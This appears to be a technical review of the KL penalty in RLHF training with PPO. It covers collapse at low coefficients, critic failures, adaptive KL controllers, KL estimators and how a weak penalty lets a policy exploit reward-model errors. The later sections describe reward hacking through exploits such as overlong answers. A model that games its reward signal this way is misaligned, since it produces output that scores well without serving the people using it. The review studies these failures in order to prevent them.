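The 1B reward models disagreed with the GPT-3.5 judge more often than they agreed with it, so a policy that optimises one of them thoroughly is likely to get low ratings from GPT-3.5, whatever the PPO settings. Chance also played a part, because other 1B runs with the same settings drifted less. A single seed at 1B could have made the settings look either fine or broken.

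The paper lists 25 implementation details but doesn't test what happens when most of them are changed. A few have obvious consequences. For example, many programs use the end-of-text token as padding to make responses equally long. Because fine-tuning code usually ignores padding, the model then never learns to stop, and its summaries run on. Other details are harmless, such as padding on the left instead of the right, which shifted the 6.9B reward model's average score by about 0.0005.

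Huang and colleagues tested reward whitening, which here divides the rewards by their standard deviation without moving the mean. The judge preferred the summaries produced without whitening, which were longer. Among summaries of similar length, the two versions did about equally well. Changing a setting can therefore appear to change quality when it mostly changes length. The right length is hard to determine because the judge may be biased towards longer summaries.

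### Runs that collapse at a low KL coefficient

The clearest case of a threshold is in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* by Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023). The "alignment tax" is the loss of other abilities during RLHF. To measure it in PPO, they first had to get PPO to work on a 3-billion-parameter model, and they describe how in an appendix.

They searched over the learning rate, the batch size, the number of passes over each batch and β. A learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶ and two passes worked best. Training was unstable with batches of 128 and 2,048 responses, so they settled on 512. They then varied β. Between 0.3 and 0.05, a smaller coefficient gave a higher final reward, in line with the ordering Zheng and colleagues saw. Below 0.05, the model collapsed before it reached its best reward and ended up worse than at 0.05. More than 20 independent runs supported this.

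In theory this shouldn't happen. The best policy for a smaller β always has a reward at least as high as the best policy for a larger one, because the penalty subtracts less from it. So the collapse was a failure to reach the optimum. Its symptoms also differ from those of reward hacking. Zheng and colleagues saw long, confident answers with rising rewards, but in the 3B runs the model suddenly refused to answer or stopped mid-sentence, responses became shorter, and the reward dropped. Monitoring only for growing length would miss this failure.

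Lin and colleagues noticed that the critic's loss rose sharply before or at the same time as each collapse. Raising the critic's learning rate, lowering it, or changing it every ten batches helped little. They had more success when they went back to the policy from three iterations before the collapse and trained a fresh critic for one iteration before resuming policy training. The reward then went much higher than before, although training still tended to collapse again after another 10 to 20 iterations.

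The restart suggests that the critic was part of the problem, but it doesn't prove it. The restart changed the policy and the critic together, and no comparison run went back three iterations while keeping the old critic. The timing is also ambiguous, because a sudden change in the policy would itself make the critic's predictions wrong. The restart delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it.

The threshold seems to depend on how the team trained the model. Runs that trained only LoRA adapters could reach a better reward because they didn't collapse so early. Even with the final settings, results varied enough that the team ran three seeds and kept the best model. The stability threshold of 0.05 is therefore a result for one 3B model in one code base.

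### Critic failures in longer runs

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) also attributes PPO's failures on long reasoning problems to the value model. The paper identifies two causes, both of which fit the mechanisms described earlier: the value model starts out biased, and the final reward fades over many tokens.

Maity (2026), in *SAFE*, proposes a more elaborate remedy. The method trains two critics with outputs V₁ and V₂ and combines them as

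V = −α log[ ½( e^(−V₁/α) + e^(−V₂/α) ) ]

This lies between the average and the lower of the two critics' predictions. For example, if they predict 1 and 2 and α is 0.5, it is 1.28. This is meant to avoid overestimates, which Maity considers a major source of instability. The method also penalises a positive KL estimate more strongly when the policy's entropy is low, and adjusts the distance it allows according to how fast the reward is changing.

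One run, with two critics and a standard KL penalty, shows how quickly training can go wrong after a long stable period.

| Step | KL estimate | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | −0.09 | 0.71 |
| 1,450 | +0.12 | 0.70 |
| 1,500 | +1.36 | 0.59 |
| 1,550 | +2.89 | 0.41 |

These KL figures are averages per token, so 2.89 is very large. The worst summarisation run above reached 85 nats for summaries of up to 53 tokens, or about 1.6 nats per token.

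Maity reports that the full method averaged a reward of 0.725 during training on a 3B model, compared with 0.689 for PPO, and had hardly any crashes. The evidence is thin because this is a single-author preprint and the reward is the training reward, which can rise while quality falls. An intermediate version, with two critics and a penalty only on positive KL estimates, scored 0.672, below plain PPO. Its critic loss jumped above 0.1 on 1,256 occasions, compared with 28 for PPO, and each method had two crashes in which the reward fell by more than 20%. Adding a second critic therefore made value learning less stable in this setting, unless the KL rule was the cause.

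Some of the figures also need checking. The paper says the intermediate version controlled KL "substantially better", but gives its average absolute KL as 0.241 and PPO's as 0.131. The other KL measurements favour the intermediate version, so the two numbers may have been swapped. Maity also reports a p-value below 10⁻¹⁵ for the difference in reward over 2,000 steps. A value that small almost certainly comes from treating each training step as an independent sample, and it is little help in predicting what would happen with a new seed.

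### Runs that stay stable, and the comparison with DPO

PPO training isn't always unstable. When Hu and colleagues trained a 7B Llama 2 model with settings from their OpenRLHF framework, the reward rose steadily while the KL distance and the losses stayed stable. They used a policy learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, as Zheng and colleagues did, and their framework includes many of the same safeguards, such as reward normalisation and a critic that starts from the reward model.

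This shows that a good configuration exists, but the run was fairly short. One pass over 80,000 prompts in batches of 1,024 comes to 78 batches, or about 625 gradient steps, while the summarisation runs went through almost 2,000 batches. A failure that only appears late in training would not have had time to develop. Hu and colleagues also had an incentive to choose settings that suited their own framework, and they don't report how many others they tried.

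They compared the result with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative that trains the policy on pairs of responses without a separate reward model or a critic. DPO minimises

−log σ( β log[ π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ] − β log[ π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ] )

where y_w is the preferred response and y_l the other one. In effect, the log ratio between the policy and the reference model takes the place of the reward. This removes most of the settings that make PPO difficult, so the question is whether PPO's extra trouble pays off.

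On 160 prompts, with GPT-4 as judge, PPO beat the fine-tuned model 63.5% of the time and DPO beat it 60.1% of the time. Each figure has a standard error of 3.8 points, so the 3.4-point gap could easily be due to chance. PPO's responses were also 12% longer on average, which may have raised its win rate.

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) found that well-tuned PPO outperformed DPO on tasks ranging from dialogue to code generation. Huang and colleagues found that the reward implied by a DPO model predicted human choices less accurately than an ordinary reward model, at all three model sizes and with all four seeds. This is a weakness in the signal DPO learns from, but the comparison didn't directly test the responses DPO produces. Overall, the evidence suggests that PPO can do better than DPO when it is well tuned, though a team that can only do one or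 two runs may not get that benefit.

### Published settings

Published KL coefficients differ by a factor of 50. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), from Anthropic, is at the low end. Zheng and colleagues report that it used 0.001.

| Study | Model | Policy learning rate | Critic learning rate | Responses per batch | Gradient steps per batch | β |
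|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 7B | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.65 × 10⁻⁶ | 128 | 4 per pass | 0.05 |
| Huang and colleagues | 1B to 6.9B | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 512 | 4 | 0.05 |
| Lin and colleagues | 3B | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | Several | 512 | 32 | 0.05 and above |
| Hu and colleagues | 7B | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 9 × 10⁻⁶ | 1,024 | 8 | 0.01 (in a 70B example) |
| Bai and colleagues | – | – | – | – | – | 0.001 |

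The learning rates are easier to compare when multiplied by the number of steps per batch, which gives a rough idea of how far the policy's weights can move before it generates new responses. The products are 4 × 10⁻⁶ for Hu and colleagues, 12 × 10⁻⁶ for Huang and colleagues and 32 × 10⁻⁶ for Lin and colleagues (if each of their update batches of 32 responses is one step). By this estimate, the weights could move up to eight times as far per batch in the runs that collapsed most readily as in the ones that stayed stable. This is only a possible explanation for the collapses, because the models, data and software also differed, but it would be easy to test.

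The KL coefficients cannot be compared in this way, because the effect of β depends on the size of the rewards. In one of the settings that Zheng and colleagues tried, rewards are normalised and clipped at ±0.3, so a response can gain at most 0.6 points. At β = 0.05, the KL penalty exceeds that gain once the policy moves more than 12 nats from the reference model. The 1B reward models of Huang and colleagues gave scores from about −5.5 to 8.3 on their test data. At the same coefficient, the penalty would exceed that range of 13.7 points only after about 275 nats. Even within that study, the scores of the 6.9B reward models had a standard deviation 40% larger than those of the 2.8B models, so the same β was a weaker penalty for the larger model.

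The effect of the KL coefficient β also depends on response length, because the penalty adds up over all the tokens in a response. If the policy drifts by 0.05 nats per token and β is 0.05, the penalty is 0.13 points for a 53-token summary and 2.5 points for a 1,000-token answer. A coefficient that hardly affects summaries could dominate the reward in a task with long answers.

Zheng and colleagues found the KL penalty critical, but they report that the Anthropic team saw no significant effect from it. The size of the coefficient may explain this apparent disagreement. With Anthropic's coefficient of 0.001, a drift of 100 nats lowers the reward by only 0.1 points. Unless the rewards were very small, the penalty was too weak to have much effect, so we can't infer from the Anthropic result what a stronger one would have done.

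## How does the KL coefficient drift during training?

The strength of a given β differs between setups, and it can also change within a single run. Coefficient drift is a change in the KL coefficient, or in its size relative to the reward, that nobody decided on. Three situations are easy to mix up:

- A controller changes β during training to hold the KL distance near a target.
- β stays fixed but the scale of the reward changes, which makes the penalty relatively weaker or stronger.
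- β and the reward scale both stay fixed, but the policy ends up at a different KL distance in each run.

Variation in the KL distance alone is not coefficient drift. It still makes runs harder to compare, which is why Ziegler and colleagues built their controller.

### The same β, different distances

Ziegler and colleagues noticed that models trained with the same β but different random seeds sometimes finished at quite different KL distances. Huang and colleagues' 1B summarisation runs are a more extreme example.

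β and the reward together determine the best possible policy, but most runs stop before reaching it, so two runs with the same β and reward can end with different policies. On a sentiment task with a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the highest reward available at each KL distance. After two million continuations, their policies were still well below it, though longer training closed most of the gap. If the seed also changes the reward model, the best possible policy differs between runs too.

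A simplified case shows how sensitive the optimum is. Suppose the scores of the reference model's responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The KL distance of the optimal policy is then

KL = s² / (2β²)

With s = 1, the distance is 12.5 nats at β = 0.2 and 50 nats at β = 0.1. Real scores won't follow a normal distribution that far into the tail, so the exact values mean little, but the pattern is useful. Halving β quadruples the distance, and increasing the spread of the reward model's scores by 20% increases it by 44%.

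### The adaptive KL controller

To compare models at equal distances, Ziegler and colleagues let β vary. After each batch, their rule measures the KL distance and computes

e = clip( (KL − target) / target, −0.2, 0.2 )

β ← β (1 + 0.1e)

If the KL distance is above the target, e is positive and a correctly working controller raises β, which strengthens the penalty. The team used the controller for the two style tasks, with targets of 6 nats for descriptive text and 10 for cheerful text. For summarisation they kept β fixed, at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

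With a target of 10 nats, the rule works out as follows.

| Measured KL | e | Change in β per update | Updates to halve or double β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.2 | −2% | 34 to halve |
| 8 | −0.2 | −2% | 34 to halve |
| 9 | −0.1 | −1% | 69 to halve |
| 10 | 0 | None | – |
| 11 | +0.1 | +1% | 70 to double |
| 12 | +0.2 | +2% | 35 to double |
| 100 | +0.2 | +2% | 35 to double |

β can change by at most 2% per update, and it falls at that rate whenever the KL distance is below 80% of the target. That sounds gentle, but it compounds. After 100 such updates, β is at 13% of its starting value, and getting back takes about 102 updates at the full upward rate. The style runs had about 1,950 updates, and the rule as published has no upper or lower limit on β.

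Each update multiplies the previous value of β, so β depends on the sum of all past errors, not just the latest one. The policy starts out identical to the reference model, so the KL distance is zero and β falls at the full rate from the first batch. If the distance then grows by 0.1 nats per update towards a target of 10, β will be down to about 16% of its starting value when the distance reaches the target. The controller starts raising β only after that, so a policy that is still moving away from the reference model will overshoot the target.

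### Faster and slower versions

Schulman and colleagues had already included an adaptive penalty in the original PPO paper. Their rule doubles β if the KL distance is more than 1.5 times the target, halves it if the distance is less than the target divided by 1.5, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The rule can raise β tenfold in four updates, while the 2019 controller needs about 116.

The faster rule suits the distance from the previous policy. That distance starts again from zero with every batch, so an error in β does damage quickly and needs a quick correction. Distance from the reference model accumulates over the whole run, and a rule that kept doubling and halving β would probably make that distance swing back and forth. Schulman and colleagues reported that the starting value of β hardly mattered under the faster rule. Adapting β gained little, though, as the best adaptive setting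 scored 0.74 on their robotics tasks and the best fixed β scored 0.72.

Public code usually replaces the constant 0.1 with the number of responses in the batch divided by a setting called the horizon, often 10,000. With 1,024 responses per batch this gives 0.102, close to the published value. With 64 responses it gives 0.0064, so β can change by at most 0.13% per update. After 100 updates at the maximum rate of decrease, β is still at 88% of its starting value, compared with 13% when the constant is 0.1. The controller's speed therefore depends on the number of responses processed rather than the number of updates. Copying the constant 0.1 into code with small batches makes β change much faster per response than in the original.

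The constant also varies. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) uses the same rule in its experiments, with the constant set to 0.2 in most cases. At that value, β could fall by 4% per update, which would leave it at 1.7% of its starting value after 100 such updates.

The controller is less common now. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* reports that TRL, an open-source library for training language models, removed its version in a rewrite, and that practitioners now tend to use a small fixed β or no penalty.

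### Loose targets and sudden jumps

The adaptive controller raises β when KL is above the target and lowers it when KL is below. Suppose the reward has levelled off and the policy has settled at 5 nats, but the target is 10. A fixed β would leave the policy there. The controller keeps lowering β until the policy moves further from the reference model, towards text on which the reward model's scores are less reliable. A target that is too high can therefore be worse than a fixed β, even when the code works correctly.

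The main argument against using the controller as a safeguard is that it moves the policy a fixed distance from the reference model whether or not this raises the reward model's score. With a fixed β, the policy moves far only if the score rises enough to outweigh the KL penalty. A fixed KL target is useful for comparing two reward models at 10 nats, but it's a strange goal for a model that people will use.

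The controller is also slow to respond when the KL distance grows quickly. In the failing run that Maity recorded, the KL estimate grew by a factor of 24 in 100 steps. With one controller update per step, the 2019 rule could have raised β by at most a factor of 7.2 in that time, and by only 2.7 in the first 50 steps, when the reward was already falling. The clip on e causes the delay, since a KL distance of ten times the target raises β by the same 2% as one 20% above it. Removing the clip would speed up the response, but a single bad measurement could then change β a great deal.

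### What a target means for longer responses

Ziegler and colleagues set their KL targets for the whole response, which was always 24 tokens in the style tasks. The same target is much tighter on a task with longer responses.

| Response length | Average per token at 10 nats | Typical probability ratio per token |
|---|---|---|
| 24 tokens | 0.42 nats | 1.52 |
| 53 tokens | 0.19 nats | 1.21 |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.01 nats | 1.01 |

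Changes in response length during a run can also change β. If the policy differs from the reference model by 0.05 nats per token and its responses grow from 200 to 400 tokens, the total KL divergence doubles from 10 to 20 nats. The controller then raises β at its maximum rate, even though the divergence per token hasn't changed.

If responses instead shrink from 200 tokens to 100, the measured distance falls to 5 nats and β starts to fall. Responses also became shorter in the collapses that Lin and colleagues described. Their experiments varied β between runs rather than with a controller, but a controller with a per-response target might well have loosened the penalty during such a collapse.

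A per-token target avoids this. *Pixelis* (2026), which uses a more elaborate controller with limits on β, sets the target at 0.15 nats per token. But a per-token target doesn't limit the total KL of a response. A 1,000-token response can be 150 nats from the reference model and still be on target, and one very unusual word hardly changes the average.

### When the reward scale changes

A fixed β can also drift in effect. Suppose the code divides each reward by a running standard deviation σ before subtracting the KL penalty. The policy then maximises

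r/σ − β log(π/π_ref) = (1/σ) [ r − βσ log(π/π_ref) ]

The factor 1/σ in front multiplies everything, so it doesn't change which policy is best. Inside the brackets, the penalty has weight βσ, which is the effective KL coefficient relative to the original reward. If σ falls from 1 to 0.25, a β of 0.05 acts like 0.0125, even though the value in the configuration file hasn't changed. In the simplified normal case above, that makes the optimal policy's KL divergence from the reference model sixteen times as large.

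PPO tends to make the policy's responses more alike, so σ could plausibly fall if the running statistics come from those responses. A smaller σ weakens the penalty, which lets the policy concentrate further on whatever scores well. Averaging over all past rewards slows this loop but doesn't prevent it. σ can also rise if the policy finds a few responses with extreme scores, which makes the penalty stronger for every response.

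Ziegler and colleagues instead normalised the reward to mean 0 and variance 1 on responses from the reference model. That model stays fixed throughout training, so changes to the policy don't affect the scale. They needed this because some runs retrained the reward model 19 times, and each new version might otherwise have had a different spread of scores.

If the code subtracts the KL penalty from the reward before dividing the total by its standard deviation, the division scales both by the same factor and the effective KL coefficient stays the same. Normalising the advantages doesn't change the coefficient either, as long as they already include the penalty.

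Unlike a fixed β, a working controller can correct this kind of drift, though perhaps slowly. If σ falls to a quarter of its value, the policy moves further from the reference model until the KL distance passes the target, and the controller then raises β. Restoring the old effective coefficient requires quadrupling β, which takes 70 updates at the controller's maximum rate.

### Estimating the KL distance

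All of this assumes that the code measures the KL distance correctly. An exact value would require a sum over every possible response, so implementations estimate it from the responses the policy happened to write. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, discusses three estimates, usually called k1, k2 and k3. With ℓ = log π − log π_ref for a sampled token, they are

k1 = ℓ

k2 = ℓ² / 2

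k3 = ℓ + e^(−ℓ) − 1

For the earlier response "Happily! Paris.", they come to:

| Token | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happily | 2.08 | 2.16 | 1.20 |
| ! | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Paris | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| . | −0.22 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Total | 2.26 | 2.27 | 1.30 |

The k1 estimate follows directly from the definition, and its average over many samples is correct, but single values can be negative and vary a lot. The k2 estimate is never negative and usually varies less, but its average is slightly wrong, and the error grows as the two models move apart. The k3 estimate adds the correction e^(−ℓ) − 1 to k1. This leaves the average unchanged because e^(−ℓ) is the ratio π_ref/π, which averages exactly 1 over the policy's samples. The correction is large when ℓ is very negative, which keeps k3 from dropping below zero.

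Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, compared the k1, k2 and k3 estimators on a toy problem with 100 possible responses. k2 was more accurate than k1 with few samples but less accurate with many, because of its bias. Overall, k3 was the most accurate.

Another option is to sample only the preceding text and compute the exact KL divergence over the whole vocabulary at each token position. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* develops an estimator along these lines, because plain sampling has high variance and can give negative estimates. The exact calculation needs more memory, so most RLHF code scores only the sampled tokens.

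Systematic error is probably a bigger problem for the controller than random error, which tends to cancel over time. If estimates from single responses have a standard deviation of 5 nats around a true KL of 10, the average over 1,024 responses is typically off by 0.16 nats. Over 32 responses the error is about 0.9 nats, enough to move β by up to 1% in the wrong direction.

### Negative KL estimates

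The averages of k1 and k3 are correct only if the sampled tokens really came from the distribution whose probabilities the code uses. PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, the documentation for a ready-made k3 function, warns about this. Suppose the generation software actually sampled from a different distribution μ, because it used a different temperature, discarded unlikely tokens or enforced a minimum length. The average of k1 is then

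KL(μ ‖ π_ref) − KL(μ ‖ π)

The expected KL estimate is negative whenever the sampling distribution μ is closer to the reference model than to the policy. True KL divergence is never negative, so a clearly negative average over a large batch points to a mismatch between μ and the policy rather than sampling noise.

For example, suppose a response is still below the minimum length, and the reference model gives the end-of-text token a probability of 0.50 while the policy gives it 0.95. The software therefore has to draw a different token. All the other tokens together have a probability of 0.50 under the reference model and 0.05 under the policy. If the policy has reduced their probabilities by the same factor, k1 at this token is log(0.05/0.50), or −2.3 nats.

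Suppose the rest of the response adds 7 nats and the target is 6. The code measures 4.7 nats, which is below 80% of the target, so the controller lowers β by 2% when it should raise it. If the measured average stays negative, e stays at −0.2 and β falls by 2% at every update, leaving 0.2% of its starting value after 300 updates. This example is calculated from the controller's update rule, not taken from a recorded run, but nothing in the rule would prevent the decline. The weaker penalty lets the policy move further away, and the overshoot may go unnoticed because the KL measurement is wrong.

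Some code replaces negative KL estimates with zero. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023) describes this in AlpacaFarm, an open-source RLHF framework, and notes that it reduces the variance but biases the estimate. If the code does this for each token, the estimate for the example response is 2.48 nats instead of 2.26. A controller would then keep β slightly too high, which is safer than keeping it too low. Switching to k3 also removes negative values, but k3 doesn't estimate the KL distance on mismatched samples either, so the switch hides the mismatch without fixing it. The proper fix is to score tokens under the distribution that produced them.

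### Penalty in the reward or in the loss

Even when the KL is measured correctly, the penalty may not have the effect β suggests. PPO for RLHF puts the penalty in the reward, where the code treats the KL estimate as a constant. The alternative is to add the estimate to the training loss and differentiate through it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which replaces the critic with comparisons between several responses to the same prompt, made this alternative popular.

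The difficulty with the loss is that changing the policy affects the KL distance in two ways. It changes the log ratio of each response, and it changes how often the policy writes that response. Differentiating the estimate accounts only for the first. With k1, that part averages to zero:

E[∇ log π(y)] = Σ π(y) · ∇π(y)/π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇1 = 0

Using k1 in the loss applies no penalty on average, whatever the value of β, and only adds noise. Tang and Munos showed this, and also that k2 in the loss gives the right gradient for a single token, although its average value is not the true KL. Using k3 in the loss lowers KL(π_ref ‖ π), which averages over the reference model's outputs rather than the policy's. The derivations in *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) agree on all three. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) also compares estimators by the gradient they produce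 rather than by their accuracy. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) adds that k2's gradient also becomes biased when the samples come from an older policy, though generally less than those of k1 and k3.

The direction of the KL divergence makes little difference when the penalty is strong, but a large one when it is weak. In the earlier example of two equally likely responses with scores one point apart, the intended penalty favors the higher-scoring response by 2.7 to 1 at β = 1 and by about 22,000 to 1 at β = 0.1. If each response is a single token, the reversed penalty favors it by 2.4 to 1 and 20 to 1. A coefficient tuned for one penalty therefore can't be carried over to the other.

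Using the k3 estimate in the reward is worse. In the example, the policy gives the exclamation mark a probability of 0.90, and the reference model gives it 0.60. We can treat all the alternatives as a single token, with a probability of 0.10 under the policy and 0.40 under the reference model. A sensible penalty should make the exclamation mark less likely.

| Estimate in the reward | Penalty on "!" | Penalty on the alternatives |
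|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.41 | −1.39 |
| k3 | 0.07 | 1.61 |

With k1, the alternatives receive a bonus and the policy moves back towards the reference model, whereas k3 gives them the larger penalty, so the policy moves further away. This penalty grows as the alternatives become rarer.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tested four of these combinations by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems. The reward depended on whether the answer was correct, and β ranged from 0.05 to 1.

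| Estimate | Placement | Average effect of the penalty | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | Reward | Lowers KL(π ‖ π_ref), as intended | Stable |
| k1 | Loss | None, apart from noise | Often unstable |
| k3 | Loss | Lowers KL(π_ref ‖ π) at each token | Stable |
| k3 | Reward | Can push the policy away from the reference model | Partial or complete collapse at every β |

The k1-in-loss runs were less predictable than the table suggests. Llama's training was stable only at β = 0.1, and the paper is inconsistent about whether Qwen's was stable at that value. Where training was stable, performance was similar to performance without a penalty, as the mathematics predicts.

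Between the two stable options, k1 in the reward did better. At β = 0.05, it gave Qwen a relative improvement of 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training data. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%. Shah and colleagues credit the unbiased gradient, but some of the advantage may come from a weaker effective penalty. The reversed penalty can hold the policy closer to the reference model at the same β, and lower values of β gave higher scores with both placements.

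Tang and Munos plotted training reward against KL distance, which avoids this problem. With an 8B Llama model on similar mathematics problems, the reversed penalty and the intended one gave much the same curve. A difference appeared only when the two models were far apart. When they trained the 8B model to match a 70B one by minimising the KL distance alone, training with k3 in the loss made little progress, while the correct gradient worked. Training was faster still when the gradient included each token's effect on the KL distance at later tokens. A token-by-token loss omits this effect, but PPO with the penalty in the reward includes it because each advantage counts the later penalties.

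The effective KL coefficient can also drift when the KL penalty is in the loss rather than the reward, because normalising the advantages then rescales the reward but not the penalty. GRPO divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards for the same prompt. For a right-or-wrong reward and a success rate p, this standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so the effective coefficient is 0.5β when the policy solves a problem half the time and 0.22β when it solves it 95% of the time. The penalty therefore becomes weaker relative to the reward on prompts the policy has nearly mastered, even if β is fixed.

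### A penalty with the wrong sign

A coding mistake can also reverse the penalty. The sign error that Ziegler and colleagues described, which left the text fluent, shows why the details matter. Negating the whole penalised reward would have made the policy maximise −r + β log(π/π_ref), which pays it to move away from the reference model and would usually produce incoherent text. But the bug's second sign change cancelled the first for the penalty term, so the policy in effect maximised

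−r − β log(π/π_ref)

The KL distance could have looked normal throughout, so a controller would have had nothing to correct. The team suggested letting any labeler stop a run, as Toyota's factory workers can stop the production line.

If a sign error affects only the penalty, a controller makes the problem worse. The penalty rewards the policy for moving away from the reference model, so the KL distance passes the target and the controller raises β. The higher β increases that reward, and β and the KL distance rise together until the run fails or someone stops it.

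## How does a weaker KL penalty let the policy exploit the reward model?

Lowering the KL coefficient β changes which policy earns the highest penalised reward, whether someone chose the lower value or the coefficient drifted there. This would be true even if PPO optimised perfectly. The formula for the best policy shows how quickly an error in the reward model becomes worth exploiting as β falls.

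### The best policy for a given β

For a single prompt, the policy's average penalised reward is

J(π) = Σ π(y) [ r(y) − β ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

where the sum runs over every possible response y. The best policy given earlier, the reference model's distribution tilted towards high reward, is in full

π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

The constant Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) over all responses, and its only job is to make the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

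r(y) = β ln( π_opt(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β ln Z

If we put this in place of r(y) in the first formula, the reference model's terms cancel and leave

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π_opt)

β ln Z does not depend on the policy, and the KL term is smallest when π equals π_opt, so no other policy does better than π_opt.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, pointed out that the best policy under a KL penalty is a Bayesian posterior, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood. A smaller β makes each point of reward count as stronger evidence that a response is good. If the reward model overrates a response by δ points, the odds of that response rise by a factor of exp(δ/β), just as they would if the extra points were deserved.

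### How a rare exploit takes over

Suppose the reference model gives ordinary answers 99% of the time, and the other 1% contain a trick that the reward model overrates. Ordinary answers score 1 and are worth 1, while answers with the trick score 3 but are worth 0. The best policy at each β is then as follows.

| β | Responses that use the exploit | Average score | Average real quality | KL distance (nats) |
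|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1% | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 1 | 6.9% | 1.14 | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 36% | 1.71 | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 99.6% | 2.99 | 0.004 | 4.56 |

The exploit appears in half of all responses when its two-point advantage divided by β equals ln 99, or at a β of about 0.44. A fivefold reduction in β takes the policy from using the exploit occasionally to using it in almost every response, and the average score rises throughout as β falls.

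The KL distance is a weak warning sign of exploitation. If the reference policy already uses an exploit in 1% of its responses, a policy that uses it in every response has made it 100 times as likely. That change alone adds at most ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, to the KL distance, which is less than half of the 10-nat target that Ziegler and colleagues used.

Rarer exploits need a lower β, but not much lower, because the threshold depends on the logarithm of the exploit's probability. Even if the reference model produced the trick once in a million responses instead of once in a hundred, the trick would still make up half the policy's responses at a β of about 0.14. In practice rarity helps more than this, since PPO can only reinforce responses that it samples. PPO will find a 1% exploit at once, because it turns up about five times in a batch of 512. A one-in-a-million exploit would turn up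 about twice in two million samples from the reference model, so a run might well end before PPO had learned anything from it. But PPO can learn many exploits gradually. For example, a policy can reach very long answers through slightly longer ones, each scoring a little better than the last.

### Why the highest scores are unreliable

Even a reward model with purely random errors will overrate the responses it scores highest, because a lucky error helps a response reach the top. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the size of this effect. If the score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions, then a response that scores s points above average is better than average by

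s · Var(quality) / ( Var(quality) + Var(noise) )

If real quality and the reward model's error have equal variances, a response that scores two points above average is typically only one point above average in real quality. This is fairly harmless because real quality still rises with the score, though more slowly.

Gao and colleagues found that real quality fell beyond a certain point, which they attribute mostly to extrapolation. If longer answers are always better in the reward model's training data, the reward model may learn to reward length, a rule that works until the policy writes answers longer than any in that data. Length might also correlate with quality only because informative answers tend to be long, in which case padding an answer raises its score without improving it.

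A weaker KL penalty lets the policy exploit the reward model mainly through extrapolation errors, which grow as the policy's output moves away from the text the reward model was trained on. Random errors are present even when the policy hasn't moved. The gibberish in Ziegler and colleagues' sentiment experiment is an extreme case, since the classifier was trained on product reviews and the policy was continuing passages from novels. With β at zero, the best policy is to produce whichever string scores highest, and PPO came close to that.

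The KL penalty made the continuations readable again, but the classifier was still a poor measure of what people wanted. When Ziegler and colleagues compared this policy with one trained on 5,000 human comparisons, labelers preferred the one trained on human feedback in 77% of cases. A sensible β can therefore stop a policy from reaching the reward model's worst errors, but it doesn't improve the reward model.

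### Length as an exploit

Length is probably the best-documented exploit. Gao and colleagues mention that optimised policies in other InstructGPT experiments gave very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7B Llama models on three preference datasets to find out how much of PPO's apparent progress comes from length. WebGPT contains human judgments of answers to general questions, Stack uses votes on technical answers, and RLCD contains conversations with automatically generated preferences.

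One study grouped responses by length into 20-token bands and compared the rewards before and after PPO within each band. If PPO had improved the answers rather than just making them longer, rewards should have risen within the bands. The study ran the comparison at its usual KL coefficient (β) of 0.04 and again at 0.12.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
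| Average length, β = 0.04 | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Average length, β = 0.12 | 120 | 250 | 97 |
| Reward gain not explained by length, β = 0.04 | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Reward gain not explained by length, β = 0.12 | 15% | 57% | 19% |

On WebGPT, nearly all the reward gain came from longer answers. Length appears to account for less of the gain on Stack, but answers there were already close to the length limit, so PPO had little room to raise reward by making them longer.

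Tripling β shortened the WebGPT answers by almost half but barely changed answer length in the other two cases. It also lowered reward in all three, and simulated judges preferred the standard PPO responses in about 55% of comparisons. The share of the reward gain that came from length changed little. The stronger penalty reduced how far the policy moved, but much of the movement was still towards longer answers, because the reward model gave them higher scores.

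The reason is that the reward model trained on WebGPT had learned little besides length. Its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length, and it predicted the preferred answer only 61.5% of the time. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the training data so that longer answers no longer won more often, the correlation disappeared and accuracy fell to 52.6%, close to chance.

They then replaced the reward model with a formula that depends only on length:

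R = 1 − | length / target − 1 |

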